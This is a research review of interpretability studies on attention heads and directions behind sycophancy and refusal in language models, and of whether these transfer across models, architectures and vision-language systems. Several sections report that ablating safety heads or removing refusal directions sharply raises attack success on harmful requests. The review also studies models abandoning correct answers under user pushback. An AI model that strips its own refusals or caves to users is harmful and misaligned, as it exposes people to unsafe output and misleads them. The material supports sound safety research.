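On TruthfulQA, steering the MLP layers or the residual stream worked less well than steering the attention heads. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, about a fifth of TruthfulQA. If the test set was that size, Gemma-3 abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Llama 3.2 abandoned 44 of 85 without steering and 21 of 84 with it, a drop much too large to be a likely result of chance.

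Transfer to the two exams was partial. The rate fell in every case, but by less than one point for Gemma-3 on ARC, and for Llama 3.2 on MMLU a simple instruction lowered it just as much. Both exams tested transfer to new questions, rather than to a different behaviour.

Genadi and colleagues came closer to testing across behaviours. They compared their sycophancy heads with heads from earlier work on truthfulness, which had found directions in attention heads that make models answer more accurately. In Gemma-3, about ten of the top 32 heads for sycophancy were also among the top 32 for truthfulness. Two random lists of 32 from the model's 272 heads would share about four. Part of the excess may arise because the top heads for both behaviours are concentrated in the same layers.

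Steering along the truthful directions improved the accuracy of both the first and the second answer but left the share of abandoned answers unchanged. Steering along the sycophancy directions reduced that share and had little effect on accuracy. On average, the two directions within a head pointed slightly away from each other (a cosine similarity of −0.22, where −1 means opposite and 0 unrelated).

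The behavioural part of this comparison depends on Gemma-3, where the benefit of sycophancy steering is uncertain. If that benefit holds up, the comparison shows that a shared list of heads can be misleading. If one head affects the two behaviours along different directions, an intervention that helps with one may do nothing for the other.

### Three ways to agree with a user

Sycophancy may be more than one behaviour. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divided it into agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval, and yielding to avoid conflict. They gave Gemma-2-9B a persona for each, plus a neutral one, and ran all four on the same 948 situations.

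From layer 14 onwards, probes on the model's activations classified the three modes without error. This alone proves little, because each persona has its own prompt and the probes may be detecting which prompt was used. When Jain and colleagues removed the personas and used only the situations to bring out each mode, accuracy was still 96.7 per cent. But the situations also differ in wording, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may be detecting patterns in the text.

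The researchers removed each of 96 attention heads in six of the model's layers, and found that the three modes had much more in common, relying on largely the same heads. Removing any one of 26 heads disrupted warm agreement more than flattery or conflict avoidance, but no head was selective for either of those two.

The heads that matter for one kind of sycophancy mostly matter for the others, at least in this model, but their effect is small. Removing all the highest-priority heads for warm agreement together caused less than 5 per cent of the disruption attributed to the whole layer. Some of these heads also compensated for one another, which is another example of self-repair.

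Adding eight leading directions for flattery to a neutral run reproduced 98 per cent of the shift that the flattery persona causes. The equivalent figure was 86 per cent for warm agreement and 40 per cent for avoiding conflict. But removing such directions from a sycophantic run changed the model's predictions less than 7 per cent as much as removing the whole layer's activity did. A few directions are therefore enough to produce flattery, but none of them is necessary for it, and no head is specific to it.

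The personas were in effect instructions to be sycophantic, whereas the models that Genadi and colleagues studied backed down from correct answers without being told to. Neither study tested its heads on the other's kind of sycophancy, so the two kinds could depend on different heads.

### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

A model may refuse a question because it doesn't know the answer or because answering would be unsafe. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four nearly identical questions. In one set, the user asks for the phone number of a character in a novel that doesn't exist, a private individual in the user's building, the Library of Congress, or the building's management office. The model should refuse the first for lack of knowledge and the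 second for safety, and answer the other two.

The researchers used three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in its original form and after extra training in both kinds of refusal. They derived a direction for each kind of refusal using Arditi and colleagues' method, with the answerable questions in place of harmless requests. In the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity $c$ was between 0.70 and 0.79, so they overlap substantially.

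Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction halfway between them. This sounds like stronger evidence, but it follows from the same numbers by geometry. The projection onto the halfway direction is always

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

which gives 0.92 for $c = 0.70$ and 0.95 for $c = 0.79$. Two completely unrelated directions, with $c = 0$, would still score 0.71.

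Probes transferred well from safety refusals to knowledge refusals, but not the other way. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals classified knowledge refusals correctly 80 to 86 per cent of the time, about the same rate as for new safety refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was correct on only 58 to 63 per cent of safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. The gap was about the same in two more recent models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

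Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals depend more on the shared part of the mechanism, while knowledge refusals also depend on a later stage that assesses whether the question can be answered. A simpler possibility is that probes identify knowledge refusals, with 95 to 96 per cent accuracy, from the unfamiliar names in questions about invented people and places. A probe that learns this cue will fail on safety refusals even if the model uses the same mechanism for both.

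There is less evidence about heads. Son and colleagues scored each head by how much more its output points along a given direction on refused questions than on answerable ones. In all three models with extra training, removing the five top-scoring heads for the common direction lowered the model's activity along it more than removing random heads did. Patching these heads' activity into answerable questions raised the model's activity along that direction.

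The way the heads were selected nearly guarantees both results, because deleting the heads that contribute most to a direction will lower the total contribution unless something else compensates. The head experiments also measured only activity inside the model and did not test whether it still refused. Son and colleagues caution that identifying these heads does not by itself establish a complete causal circuit.

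Comparing head scores is more informative about transfer. Most heads contributed little to either kind of refusal, and those that contributed strongly to one tended to contribute to the other. A smaller group contributed to only one kind. Removing ten heads chosen for their contribution to what is specific to knowledge refusals generally had a larger effect on knowledge questions than on safety questions. In the Gemma model, however, the same removal shifted activity on safety questions in the opposite direction.

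There is behavioural evidence for directions, but not for heads. Adding either direction to the residual stream made the models refuse answerable questions of both kinds more often. The effect was strong in Llama and weak in Gemma. This fits the earlier finding that steering along the direction for any of 11 kinds of refusal has much the same effect.

### From refusal to deception

None of these four studies tested whether heads found for refusal affect deception or sycophancy, or the reverse. The closest result is the comparison of sycophancy with truthfulness, which found partly overlapping sets of heads with different effects.

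The timing of the two decisions is a reason to expect little transfer from refusal to deception. A model usually decides whether to refuse by the first words of its answer, while in the deception experiments the first juncture came on average 57 to 67 per cent of the way through the reasoning. A head that affects refusal by carrying information to the start of the answer may have no influence on a decision reached forty sentences later. But both decisions depend on what the situation is about, so heads that carry that information could easily matter for both.

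Gemma-2-9B would be a convenient model for a first test. Jain and colleagues have already tested how removing its heads affects three kinds of sycophancy, and Son and colleagues have scored the heads of a version with extra refusal training. Researchers could remove the heads that score highest for refusal and count how often the model then abandons correct answers when a user objects. They should also count how often it corrects wrong answers, which Gemma-3 did in 11 per cent of cases. If both rates fell, the heads would probably be involved in responding to disagreement of any kind.

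A test on deception should count deceptive actions, as the steering experiment did, instead of measuring the probability of one sentence. It should record refusals separately, since a model that declines to play the car seller hasn't become more honest. It should also test transfer in both directions, because the probes for the two kinds of refusal show that transfer in one direction doesn't reliably predict transfer in the other. It would also need a comparison task, such as honest decisions of similar difficulty.

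## Does a finding in one model hold in another?

Suppose researchers showed that the same few heads in Gemma-2-9B matter for both refusal and deception. A developer with a different model could not use those heads' numbers to find equivalent ones, because a head's number identifies it only within its own model. Lists of safety heads do overlap, however, between models trained from the same base. Separately trained models resemble each other more loosely, for example in how their heads are arranged. A refusal direction seems to have counterparts even in models without attention heads.

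### What "the same head" means

The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. A layer's attention output is a sum with one term per head, so swapping two heads together with all their weights doesn't change the model's behaviour. A layer of 32 heads has 32! equivalent orderings, or about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$, and a model's random initial weights largely determine which one it ends up with. The order of the layers does matter, because each layer works on the output of earlier ones. It therefore makes sense to compare the depth of the refusal heads in two models, but not their head numbers.

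*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five "axes of correspondence", or ways in which components of two models could match. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers compare cells in different brains by their function, connections and gene expression. The refusal examples in the table are illustrations.

| Axis | What matches | Example for refusal |
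|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the components do, wherever they are | Both models have heads that carry the harmful part of a request to the start of the answer |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | These heads form after about the same amount of text |
| Positional | The layer, or the relative depth | They sit about halfway through both networks |
| Relational | How they interact with other components | In both models, one head triggers several later heads that strengthen refusal |
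| Configurational | Their place in the space of weights or activity | One model's refusal direction is a rotated version of the other's |

Trott regards a shared function as the minimum for calling two components the same, and the other axes as ways to become more confident that they are. Induction heads do well by these criteria. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and always work with an earlier head that attends to the previous token.

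Models can have similarly arranged components that differ in importance. Frank found a gate that influences later heads in three models from three developers, but ablating groups of heads removed most refusals in Phi-4-mini and almost none in Gemma-2-2B.

### A head that every model learns

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on one of the simplest kinds of head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The test used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size came in nine versions, trained on the same data from different random starting weights (seeds). For every head in these 36 models, at 16 points in training, Trott calculated the average attention to the previous token over sentences from ten English stories:

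$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} A_{t,\,t-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $A_{t,t-1}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to the token before it. A head with a score of 0.8 puts, on average, 80 per cent of its attention on the previous token.

In all four model sizes, the highest score in the network rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95 per cent of the variation across all models and checkpoints. In larger models, the score began to rise slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher level.

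The heads' locations were less regular. In the smallest model, the heads usually formed in one of two neighbouring layers, depending on the seed. The locations had little in common across model sizes, apart from some tendency for the scores to peak in the middle layers.

The high $R^2$ makes the agreement in timing look slightly stronger than it is. Each model contributes only its highest score at each checkpoint, and most checkpoints fall within the first 1,000 steps, so one shared rise is enough for a very good fit. Still, 36 models made this rise in the same small part of a 143,000-step training run, which is a real regularity. The positional result is less secure than the developmental one, because only the positional result changed when Trott used a different measure of attention to the previous token. Trott also notes that the study measured where the heads attend but did not test what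 they contribute to the model's predictions.

Trott's test covers a very simple head in a very narrow group of models. Trott means it as a lower bound, because if findings could not generalise here, there would be little hope elsewhere. That is a fair reason to start with this case, but success in the easiest case is little evidence that findings will generalise in harder ones.

Refusal is a harder case under Trott's criteria. Trott expects a mechanism to recur across models if it works directly on tokens and clearly helps predict the next one, which is what all these models are trained to do. Attending to the previous token meets both conditions. Refusal is a human category that developers add later, using different examples and different rules about what to refuse, so two models may learn it under quite different pressures.

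Recognising harm is probably closer to the simple case. A model needs to know what a request is about in order to predict the text that follows it, and Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggest that heads in Llama 2 acquired most of their contribution to refusal before safety training. We might therefore expect models to differ less in how they recognise harm than in how they turn that recognition into a refusal. Researchers could test this directly by giving several seeds of one model identical safety training and comparing the heads that matter for refusal in each.

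### Why not search every model again?

If automated tools can find the relevant components in each new model, researchers may not need to generalise findings from one model to another. Trott replies that we would still want a theory of which models resemble each other, because it would be a sign of progress and would help us make sense of the separate results.

For a developer, the objection is stronger than this reply implies. Zhou and colleagues' search took six hours on one GPU, so repeating it on a new 7-billion-parameter model is well worth the compute to avoid being wrong about where its safety heads are. But a search always returns some highest-scoring heads, whether or not they do anything specific to safety. Earlier findings give a developer predictions to check the results against. If refusal heads in ten models had the same function and the same connections to later layers, failing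 to find such heads in an eleventh would be a reason to check the search or look more closely at the model.

Trott also considers the view that interpretability should only describe individual models. This would be reasonable if a few important models stayed the same for years, but developers replace them too often. A practical objection is that few developers release several seeds or intermediate checkpoints, and the models they do release reflect commercial and research interests, which makes them a poor sample of possible models. Trott accepts this and recommends open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2. These can support careful comparisons, but they don't solve the sampling problem for commercial models.

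### Models with the same base

Head numbers carry over between models fine-tuned from the same base, such as Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, because the models start with identical heads in identical places. Zhou and colleagues used harmful requests from MaliciousInstruct to list the ten highest-scoring heads in each model. The two lists overlapped significantly, both when the researchers flattened attention and when they shrank the heads' outputs. They take this as further evidence that the heads' role in safety comes largely from pre-training.

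An overlap of even a few heads is very unlikely to be due to chance, since two random lists of ten would usually share none. It is harder to rule out that some of the shared heads may be influential on any text, because the score measures how much disabling a head changes the model's internal activity only on harmful requests. Repeating the comparison with harmless requests would show how much of the overlap is specific to safety.

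The shared heads also differ in importance between the two models. On MaliciousInstruct, flattening each model's own top heads raised the attack success rate at least four times as much in Llama-2 as in Vicuna. A developer who relied on the Llama-2 result would have looked at roughly the right heads in Vicuna but greatly overestimated the effect of flattening them.

### Separately trained models

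Refusal heads are in different places in model families that don't share a base model. Son and colleagues used the same method to score heads in their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The top heads were in the last fifth of the network in Llama and Qwen, but spread from 12 to 60 per cent of the way through in Gemma.

Comparisons between studies are less informative because the tests differ. *When Thinking Backfires* reports that the most influential refusal heads are in the lower layers, but it selected heads by what they attend to, while Son and colleagues selected them by what they write. A single model could contain both kinds at different depths, so the disagreement may not reflect a difference between models.

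### Models without attention heads

State-space models process text without attention. They keep a running summary of the text and update it at every token. In Mamba, a well-known design of this type, each layer computes

$$s_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)\,s_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, $s_t$ is the running summary and $y_t$ is what the layer adds to the residual stream. The matrices $A$ and $D$ are fixed after training, while $B_t$, $C_t$ and the step size $\Delta_t$ depend on the input, so a token can change the summary a lot or hardly at all. No component here corresponds to an attention head, so a list of safety heads cannot transfer to such a model even in principle.

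A direction could transfer between models, though. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, took refusal directions from two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and looked for their counterparts in three models with other architectures. Falcon-Mamba-7B is a pure state-space model. RWKV-6 is a recurrent model with a different update rule. Zamba2-7B is a hybrid made mostly of Mamba layers, with attention in 13 of its 81 layers.

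The same direction has different coordinates in different models, so the researchers needed a way to translate it. They ran both models on the same harmful and harmless prompts, recorded the activity as matrices $X_s$ (source) and $X_t$ (target), and found the rotation that best turns one into the other:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I}\ \lVert R X_s - X_t \rVert$$

A rotation keeps all lengths and angles, so it cannot stretch or bend a set of points to fit. The transported direction is the transformer's refusal direction after this rotation. Bosco and Srinivasan removed it from the target model's activity and measured the attack success rate on plainly harmful requests, using another language model to judge whether each answer was unsafe. As a control, they did the same with a random direction at right angles to the target's refusal direction.

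| Target model | Source of direction | Intact model | Transported direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama 3.1 | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama 3.1 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | Llama 3.1 | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama 3.1 | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

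The percentages are shares of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, so the 93.3 per cent for Zamba2 doesn't mean that 93 per cent of its refusal mechanism is in the Mamba layers.

In the control tests, removing a random direction had no harmful effect in Falcon-Mamba, so the result there is specific to the refusal direction. In RWKV-6, a random direction produced more than half of the rise, which suggests that any disturbance easily breaks refusal in that model. Incoherent outputs can also inflate the success rates. Under a stronger intervention on Zamba2's Mamba layers, even the random direction gave an 85 per cent "success" rate, but only 42 per cent of its outputs were coherent. The 93.3 per cent rate comes from a weaker intervention, with 88 per cent of outputs coherent in the first of three runs.

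### Mamba layers and attention layers in one model

Zamba2 allows an unusual comparison because its Mamba and attention layers were trained together in one model. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that control over refusal is concentrated in the Mamba layers.

The attention layers probably do have a small effect. With 180 answers per condition, a standard test comparing 16.7 per cent with the control's 8.9 per cent gives a p-value of about 0.03. The paper doesn't treat this result as decisive on its own, because its 95 per cent confidence interval (11.9 to 22.8 per cent) overlaps with the control's (5.5 to 14.0), but overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference.

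The two results also come from interventions of different strengths. When the researchers tested the Mamba layers at the same nominal strength they had used for attention, the attack success rate was 60 per cent, against 5 per cent for a random direction, and all outputs were coherent. The gap between the two kinds of layer is therefore smaller than in the headline figures, but still large.

Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the Mamba layers matter more just because there are more of them. On average, the harm signal is slightly stronger in a Mamba layer than in an attention layer (0.37 against 0.28, relative to each layer's normal activity). The total across all Mamba layers is about seven times larger than the total across all attention layers. The number of layers may be part of the explanation, but a removal covering only a band of Mamba layers still had far more effect than one covering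 all 13 attention layers. Bosco and Srinivasan did not test their explanation directly.

In any case, a search limited to attention heads would have missed most of what controls refusal in this model.

### Is it the same direction?

Bosco and Srinivasan argue that refusal is a single representation shared by all these architectures, because a rotation cannot create a direction that isn't already there. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because for any two directions, some rotation turns one into the other. They also fitted their rotation to a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, and they define the refusal direction as the difference in a model's activity between those two groups. Lining up the two models' activity will therefore tend to line up their refusal directions.

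In Falcon-Mamba, the transported direction was almost identical to the model's own refusal direction (cosine similarity 0.998), and removing the model's own direction gave nearly the same attack success rate, 41.5 per cent. The removal test therefore mainly shows that Falcon-Mamba has its own refusal direction. This is still important because it extends Arditi and colleagues' finding to a model without attention.

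Bosco and Srinivasan offer further evidence from probes that recognise harmful prompts. When they left out one category of prompts at a time, the transported probe scored lower on the same categories as the target's own probe. In the hardest category, the two scored 0.75 and 0.78, where guessing would score 0.5. But a transported probe that matched the target's own direction would also score lower on those categories.

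A test with very few labelled examples is more convincing. The researchers used between 4 and 64 labelled prompts either to fit the translation from Llama to Falcon-Mamba or to derive a direction in Falcon-Mamba from scratch. They then tested both directions on a kind of harm missing from those prompts. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the translated direction caught 74.2 per cent of harmful prompts and the one derived from scratch caught 62.8 per cent. Llama's direction therefore added information about harm that the few labelled prompts did not contain, as we would expect if the two models represent harm in similar ways.

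Codestral-Mamba, another state-space model, writes code and has had little safety training. A probe separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, but adding the refusal direction never made the model refuse before its text became incoherent. This fits the idea that models learn to recognise harm in pre-training and need safety training to act on it.

An intervention can fail to transfer between models even if a representation does. Bosco and Srinivasan built a defence on Falcon-Mamba against prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules. When a detector flagged a prompt as harmful, the defence strengthened the refusal direction and weakened a second direction associated with the character. This cut the attack success rate from 81.5 to 17.5 per cent. In RWKV-6 the defence had no effect because the detector never flagged the role-play prompts. When the researchers bypassed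 the detector and applied the same combination to every prompt, the rate rose from 19 to 57 per cent. In Zamba2 the detector worked, but the rate still rose from 0 to 8.3 per cent.

### Larger and newer models

Most of the experiments on safety heads use open models with 2 to 20 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. Frank compares models of up to 72 billion parameters, but only on the strength of individual heads. Even Bosco and Srinivasan, writing in September 2026, worked mainly with models of about 7 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024. The most capable systems of late 2026 are one to three years newer than the models in these studies. Their developers rarely publish parameter counts or full architectural details, so outsiders can't say exactly how large the gap in size is, or whether every layer has attention heads.

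Two trends among smaller models suggest different answers for frontier models. In Trott's study, previous-token heads developed more alike across the larger models than across the smaller ones. This is consistent with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that models converge as they grow and train on more data. If that trend continued, findings would transfer better between frontier models. Frank, however, found that the strongest single head had less effect on refusal in the larger model of every pair, which suggests that findings about one head will matter less as models grow. Both could be true if large models come to share mechanisms that each depend on many heads. But Trott's largest model has 410 million parameters and Frank compared only four pairs, so extending either trend to frontier models is mostly guesswork.

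*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists work on a broader range of models and model families among the field's open problems. Outside researchers can't do this work alone on closed frontier models, because ablation and patching require access to a model's internal activity. They can test whether a closed model behaves like an open one, but two models can refuse the same requests using different components. The developers would have to run the experiments themselves or give others access.

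## Do safety heads carry over to models that read images?

Vision-language models allow a cleaner test of transfer than separately trained language models. Developers usually make one by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model, so the attention heads stay in the same places and the main change is to the input. Researchers have found heads in such models that respond to harmful pictures. But none of the studies discussed here removed a text model's safety heads from the vision-language model built on it. The best direct evidence on transfer comes from studies of neurons and directions, and it is fairly positive.

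### How a language model comes to read images

The image encoder is a separate neural network that cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A projection, often a small network, then converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. If the encoder produces $z_1,\dots,z_m$ and the words of the question have the vectors $e_1,\dots,e_n$, the language model receives the sequence

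$$[P(z_1),\dots,P(z_m),\,e_1,\dots,e_n]$$

where $P$ is the projection. From then on, patches and words pass through the same layers. A head that carries the word "forge" to the end of a written request could in principle do the same with a patch that shows a forged prescription.

In practice, safety heads carry over imperfectly. Developers often train the combined model further on questions about pictures, which can change the heads' weights. They also train the projection to make pictures useful to the language model, but that doesn't guarantee that a picture of a bomb produces the same activity as the word "bomb". A safety head could therefore stop working because training altered it, or because harmful content reaches it in an unfamiliar form or not at all.

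### Heads that separate harmful from harmless prompts

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, used probes to look for safety heads. Their main dataset was MM-SafetyBench, in which the text is usually harmless and the harmful content is in the image. In one example, the text asks for detailed steps to perform the activity named at the bottom of the image, where the caption reads "illegal online gambling operation". They compared these prompts with harmless ones in the same style.

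The researchers recorded each head's output at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer, and trained one probe per head. With a tenth of the data used for training, the probes for more than half of the heads were over 80 per cent accurate. Because the information can be decoded from most heads, probe accuracy is weak evidence of which heads the model uses.

Zheng and colleagues then cut the training data to 0.1 per cent, leaving one harmful and one harmless prompt. A probe trained on two prompts can do little more than sort new ones by which of the two they resemble, so it will work only in a head whose activity varies mainly with harmfulness. Probes on a small set of heads still exceeded 80 per cent accuracy, with little variation over 20 repetitions, and the researchers named these heads safety heads.

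However, part of this accuracy may come from the image encoder. Classifiers trained on the encoder's activity separated the MM-SafetyBench prompts with 93 to 94 per cent accuracy, before the language model had processed anything. A head could score well on this dataset just by passing on what the encoder supplied. On VLGuard, a dataset in which the picture or the text can be harmful, the encoder's activity gave 50 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing, while the language model's heads gave 98 per cent. The heads must therefore carry information about the request that the picture alone doesn't contain.

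### What happened when the researchers removed them

Reducing the output of 32 safety heads to almost zero lowered the refusal rate by 15 per cent and hardly affected the model's score on MM-Vet, a general test of visual question answering. When the researchers chose the 32 heads with probes trained on more data, the model's general ability declined more. Removing 32 random heads made the model produce irrelevant answers.

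The paper is inconsistent about whether removing safety heads makes the model refuse more or less. One passage says refusals rise steadily as the researchers remove more safety heads. That is almost certainly a slip, because the abstract says removal makes attacks succeed more often, and a second experiment found the same. It used pictures to which attackers had added faint noise to make the model comply. These attacks succeeded 65.1 per cent of the time with all heads in place, about 70 per cent with 16 or 32 safety heads removed, and 93.4 per cent with 64 removed.

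The same confusion matters more in the control. The text first reports that removing random heads increased refusals, then that removing safety heads "also" reduced them. Zheng and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, so a model that gives irrelevant answers would normally score fewer refusals. If removing random heads did lower the refusal rate, the safety heads differ in that the model still works without them. That would still be evidence that they have a specific role, but weaker evidence than if removing random heads had left refusals unchanged.

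### Fewer safety heads, or a harder task?

Zheng and colleagues suggest that vision-language models are easier to attack because adding vision reduces the number of safety heads. They counted these heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model built on a version of Llama 2. Without extra safety training, LLaVA had the most safety heads when given harmful text and no picture. With pictures it had fewer, and its refusal rate was 24 per cent lower. Further safety training on pictures increased the number again and raised the refusal rate from 41.92 to 81.28 per cent.

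The first comparison doesn't show that adding vision destroyed any safety heads, because both conditions use LLaVA and only the input differs. A head counts as a safety head if a probe on it is accurate enough. Recognising harm in a picture may be harder than recognising it in a sentence, so the number of safety heads could fall even if every head worked as before. To test whether adding vision destroyed heads, researchers would have to give the same written requests to the original language model and to LLaVA.

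The second comparison is more informative because safety training did change the model. But the number of heads and the refusal rate rose together in a single model, and the training could have caused both increases without the heads causing the refusals.

### A detector made from the heads

Zheng and colleagues used the safety heads to build a detector for harmful prompts. They joined the outputs of the best heads into one vector and trained a logistic regression on it. The detector runs once, before the model writes its first word. If it flags the prompt, the system adds a warning that instructs the model to refuse. Otherwise, the system adds a note that the prompt is safe.

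On the hardest version of MM-SafetyBench, this lowered LLaVA's attack success rate from 87.21 to 3.57 per cent. The share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 94.94 to 90.03 per cent. Results were similar for MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat, two other open models of about the same size.

The detector also worked on data it was not trained on. Trained on MM-SafetyBench and tested on VLGuard, it reached 88.6 per cent accuracy, about ten points below a detector trained on VLGuard. When the researchers trained it on one kind of noise attack and tested it on another, the success rate of the second attack fell from 65.11 to 7.26 per cent. The detector transferred best to VLGuard when it used roughly 16 to 40 heads. Using more heads improved accuracy on MM-SafetyBench but reduced it on VLGuard, and randomly chosen heads transferred much worse.

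This is good evidence that the selected heads carry information about harm that isn't specific to one dataset. It doesn't show that they normally produce refusals, because here the added warning does that. LLaVA answered most of these requests even though its heads contained enough information for the detector to identify nearly all of them as harmful, which suggests that the heads don't normally produce refusals.

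### Choosing heads by removal instead

In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) adapted Ships, a score that Zhou and colleagues had developed for text models. Ships measures how much the model's final-layer activity shifts when a given head is disabled. They scored every head on 100 harmful requests that the model had refused and on 100 ordinary questions about photographs. To filter out general-purpose heads, they excluded those that ranked near the top on both sets.

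The ten highest-scoring heads were mostly in the early layers. Disabling the top five raised the attack success rate by 59 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-7B and by 67 per cent in MiniGPT-v2. The paper gives an average rise of 47 per cent. If that covers all three models in the study, the rise in Qwen-VL was only about 15 per cent.

These figures cover only requests that the model had refused at first, so the success rate started at zero and could only go up. LLaVA also refused few requests. The attack success rate was 97.86 per cent on the 1,680 questions in the main test, which leaves about 36 refusals. Refusals from a model that seldom refuses may be easy to overturn. Wang and colleagues also don't report what happens after disabling five random heads.

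| | Zheng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each head | Accuracy of a probe trained on two examples | Shift in final-layer activity without the head |
| Way of disabling heads | Output shrunk almost to nothing | Attention flattened |
| Heads disabled | 32 | 5 |
| Reported effect | Refusal rate down 15% | Attack success up 59% and 67% on requests first refused |

In Wang and colleagues' LLaVA experiment, 59 per cent of existing refusals disappeared. For Zheng and colleagues, the share is 15 per cent if their figure is a relative drop, or about 36 per cent if it is a drop of 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 41.92 per cent. So the five heads chosen by removal apparently had a larger effect on refusals than the 32 chosen by probing.

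Much of the gap between the two vision-language studies could come from how they disabled heads rather than which heads they chose. One flattened the heads' attention, and the other shrank their output. In Llama-2-7b-chat, flattening the attention of a few heads broke refusal, while shrinking the output of the same heads had almost no effect.

### Do the two methods find the same heads?

Neither paper compares the two lists of heads, and nobody else seems to have done so, although Wang and colleagues cite the earlier study and both teams used LLaVA-1.5-7B and MM-SafetyBench. The comparison would take minutes. LLaVA has 1,024 heads, so a random list of 32 and a random list of ten would share at least one head about 27 per cent of the time, and three or more less than 1 per cent.

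I expect the overlap to be small, because the two scores tend to pick out heads at different stages of processing. The probes read only the last token, so if an early head does something important at an image patch, they can't detect it until a later head has moved the result to the last token. Removal scores tend to be higher for early heads, because a disturbance there passes through every later layer. Both lists could therefore be correct but cover different parts of the same process.

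Wang and colleagues' own observations fit this explanation. In MiniGPT-v2, harmful and harmless prompts were mixed together in the early layers, separated clearly around the middle and became mixed again towards the end. They conclude that the model judges safety before it has fully understood the picture, and they built a defence on this idea. It replaces the activity $h_s$ in an earlier layer with its projection onto the activity $h_f$ of a middle layer:

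$$h_s \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\langle h_s, h_f\rangle}{\langle h_f, h_f\rangle}\,h_f$$

A probe on the model's output then decides whether to refuse. With this defence, the success rate of attacks on LLaVA in MM-SafetyBench fell from 97.86 to 0.64 per cent. But the probe already recognised those harmful prompts with 97.46 per cent accuracy without the projection, so the result is little evidence about the early heads. On VLGuard, by contrast, the projection raised accuracy from 59.19 to 94.38 per cent.

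### When the model barely attends to the bomb

Both studies look for the fault in how the model handles harmful content. In *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) trace it to an earlier step, where the language model attends too little to the dangerous part of the picture. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B "How can I make the item in the image?" and showed it either a harmless object, such as a chair, or a dangerous one, such as a bomb. Because the question was always the same, the model had to use the picture to decide whether to refuse. Attention to the object was weak in both cases, and the model tended to answer.

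To measure how well the model's activity separated the two groups, they used the Fisher discriminant ratio:

$$\mathrm{FDR} = (\mu_s-\mu_u)^{\top}(\Sigma_s+\Sigma_u+\epsilon I)^{-1}(\mu_s-\mu_u)$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ are the average activity for safe and unsafe objects, and $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_u$ describe the spread within each group. The ratio is high if the averages are far apart relative to the spread. It was low in every layer. Telling the model to refuse unsafe requests did not raise it, but adding the model's own one-sentence description of the picture raised both the ratio and the attention to the object. The absolute values mean little, because with 100 pictures per group and thousands of dimensions they depend heavily on the small constant $\epsilon$. The comparison between prompts is more trustworthy.

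The description also strongly affected answers. The table gives LLaVA's attack success rates on three benchmarks. The middle column comes from an earlier method with its own wording of the safety instruction.

| Benchmark | Unmodified | Safety instruction | Safety instruction and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 47.2% | 32.4% | 7.1% |
| FigStep | 59.3% | 52.0% | 2.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 40.1% | 26.8% | 3.5% |

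Park and colleagues attribute the improvement to stronger attention to the picture. But a description also puts the danger into words, and the language model learned to refuse dangerous requests in text before it could read pictures, so refusals could rise even if attention to the picture never changed. When the researchers kept the description and left out the picture, the two groups were less separable, so the picture does add something. This still doesn't show that the additional attention causes the refusals. The attention maps also come from only three heads that specialise in locating objects, so other heads may already have been attending to the bomb.

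### Telling the explanations apart

The two accounts predict different results from the same intervention. Researchers could record the safety heads' activity while the model reads "How can I make a bomb?" and copy it into the run with the picture of the bomb. If the model now refuses, the later layers work and the heads were missing a signal. If it still answers, either the fault is later in the model or refusal also depends on other components. A second experiment would increase attention to the image patches showing the bomb, without adding any text. Park and colleagues' account predicts more refusals, and a safety-head account predicts that removing the heads would cancel the increase.

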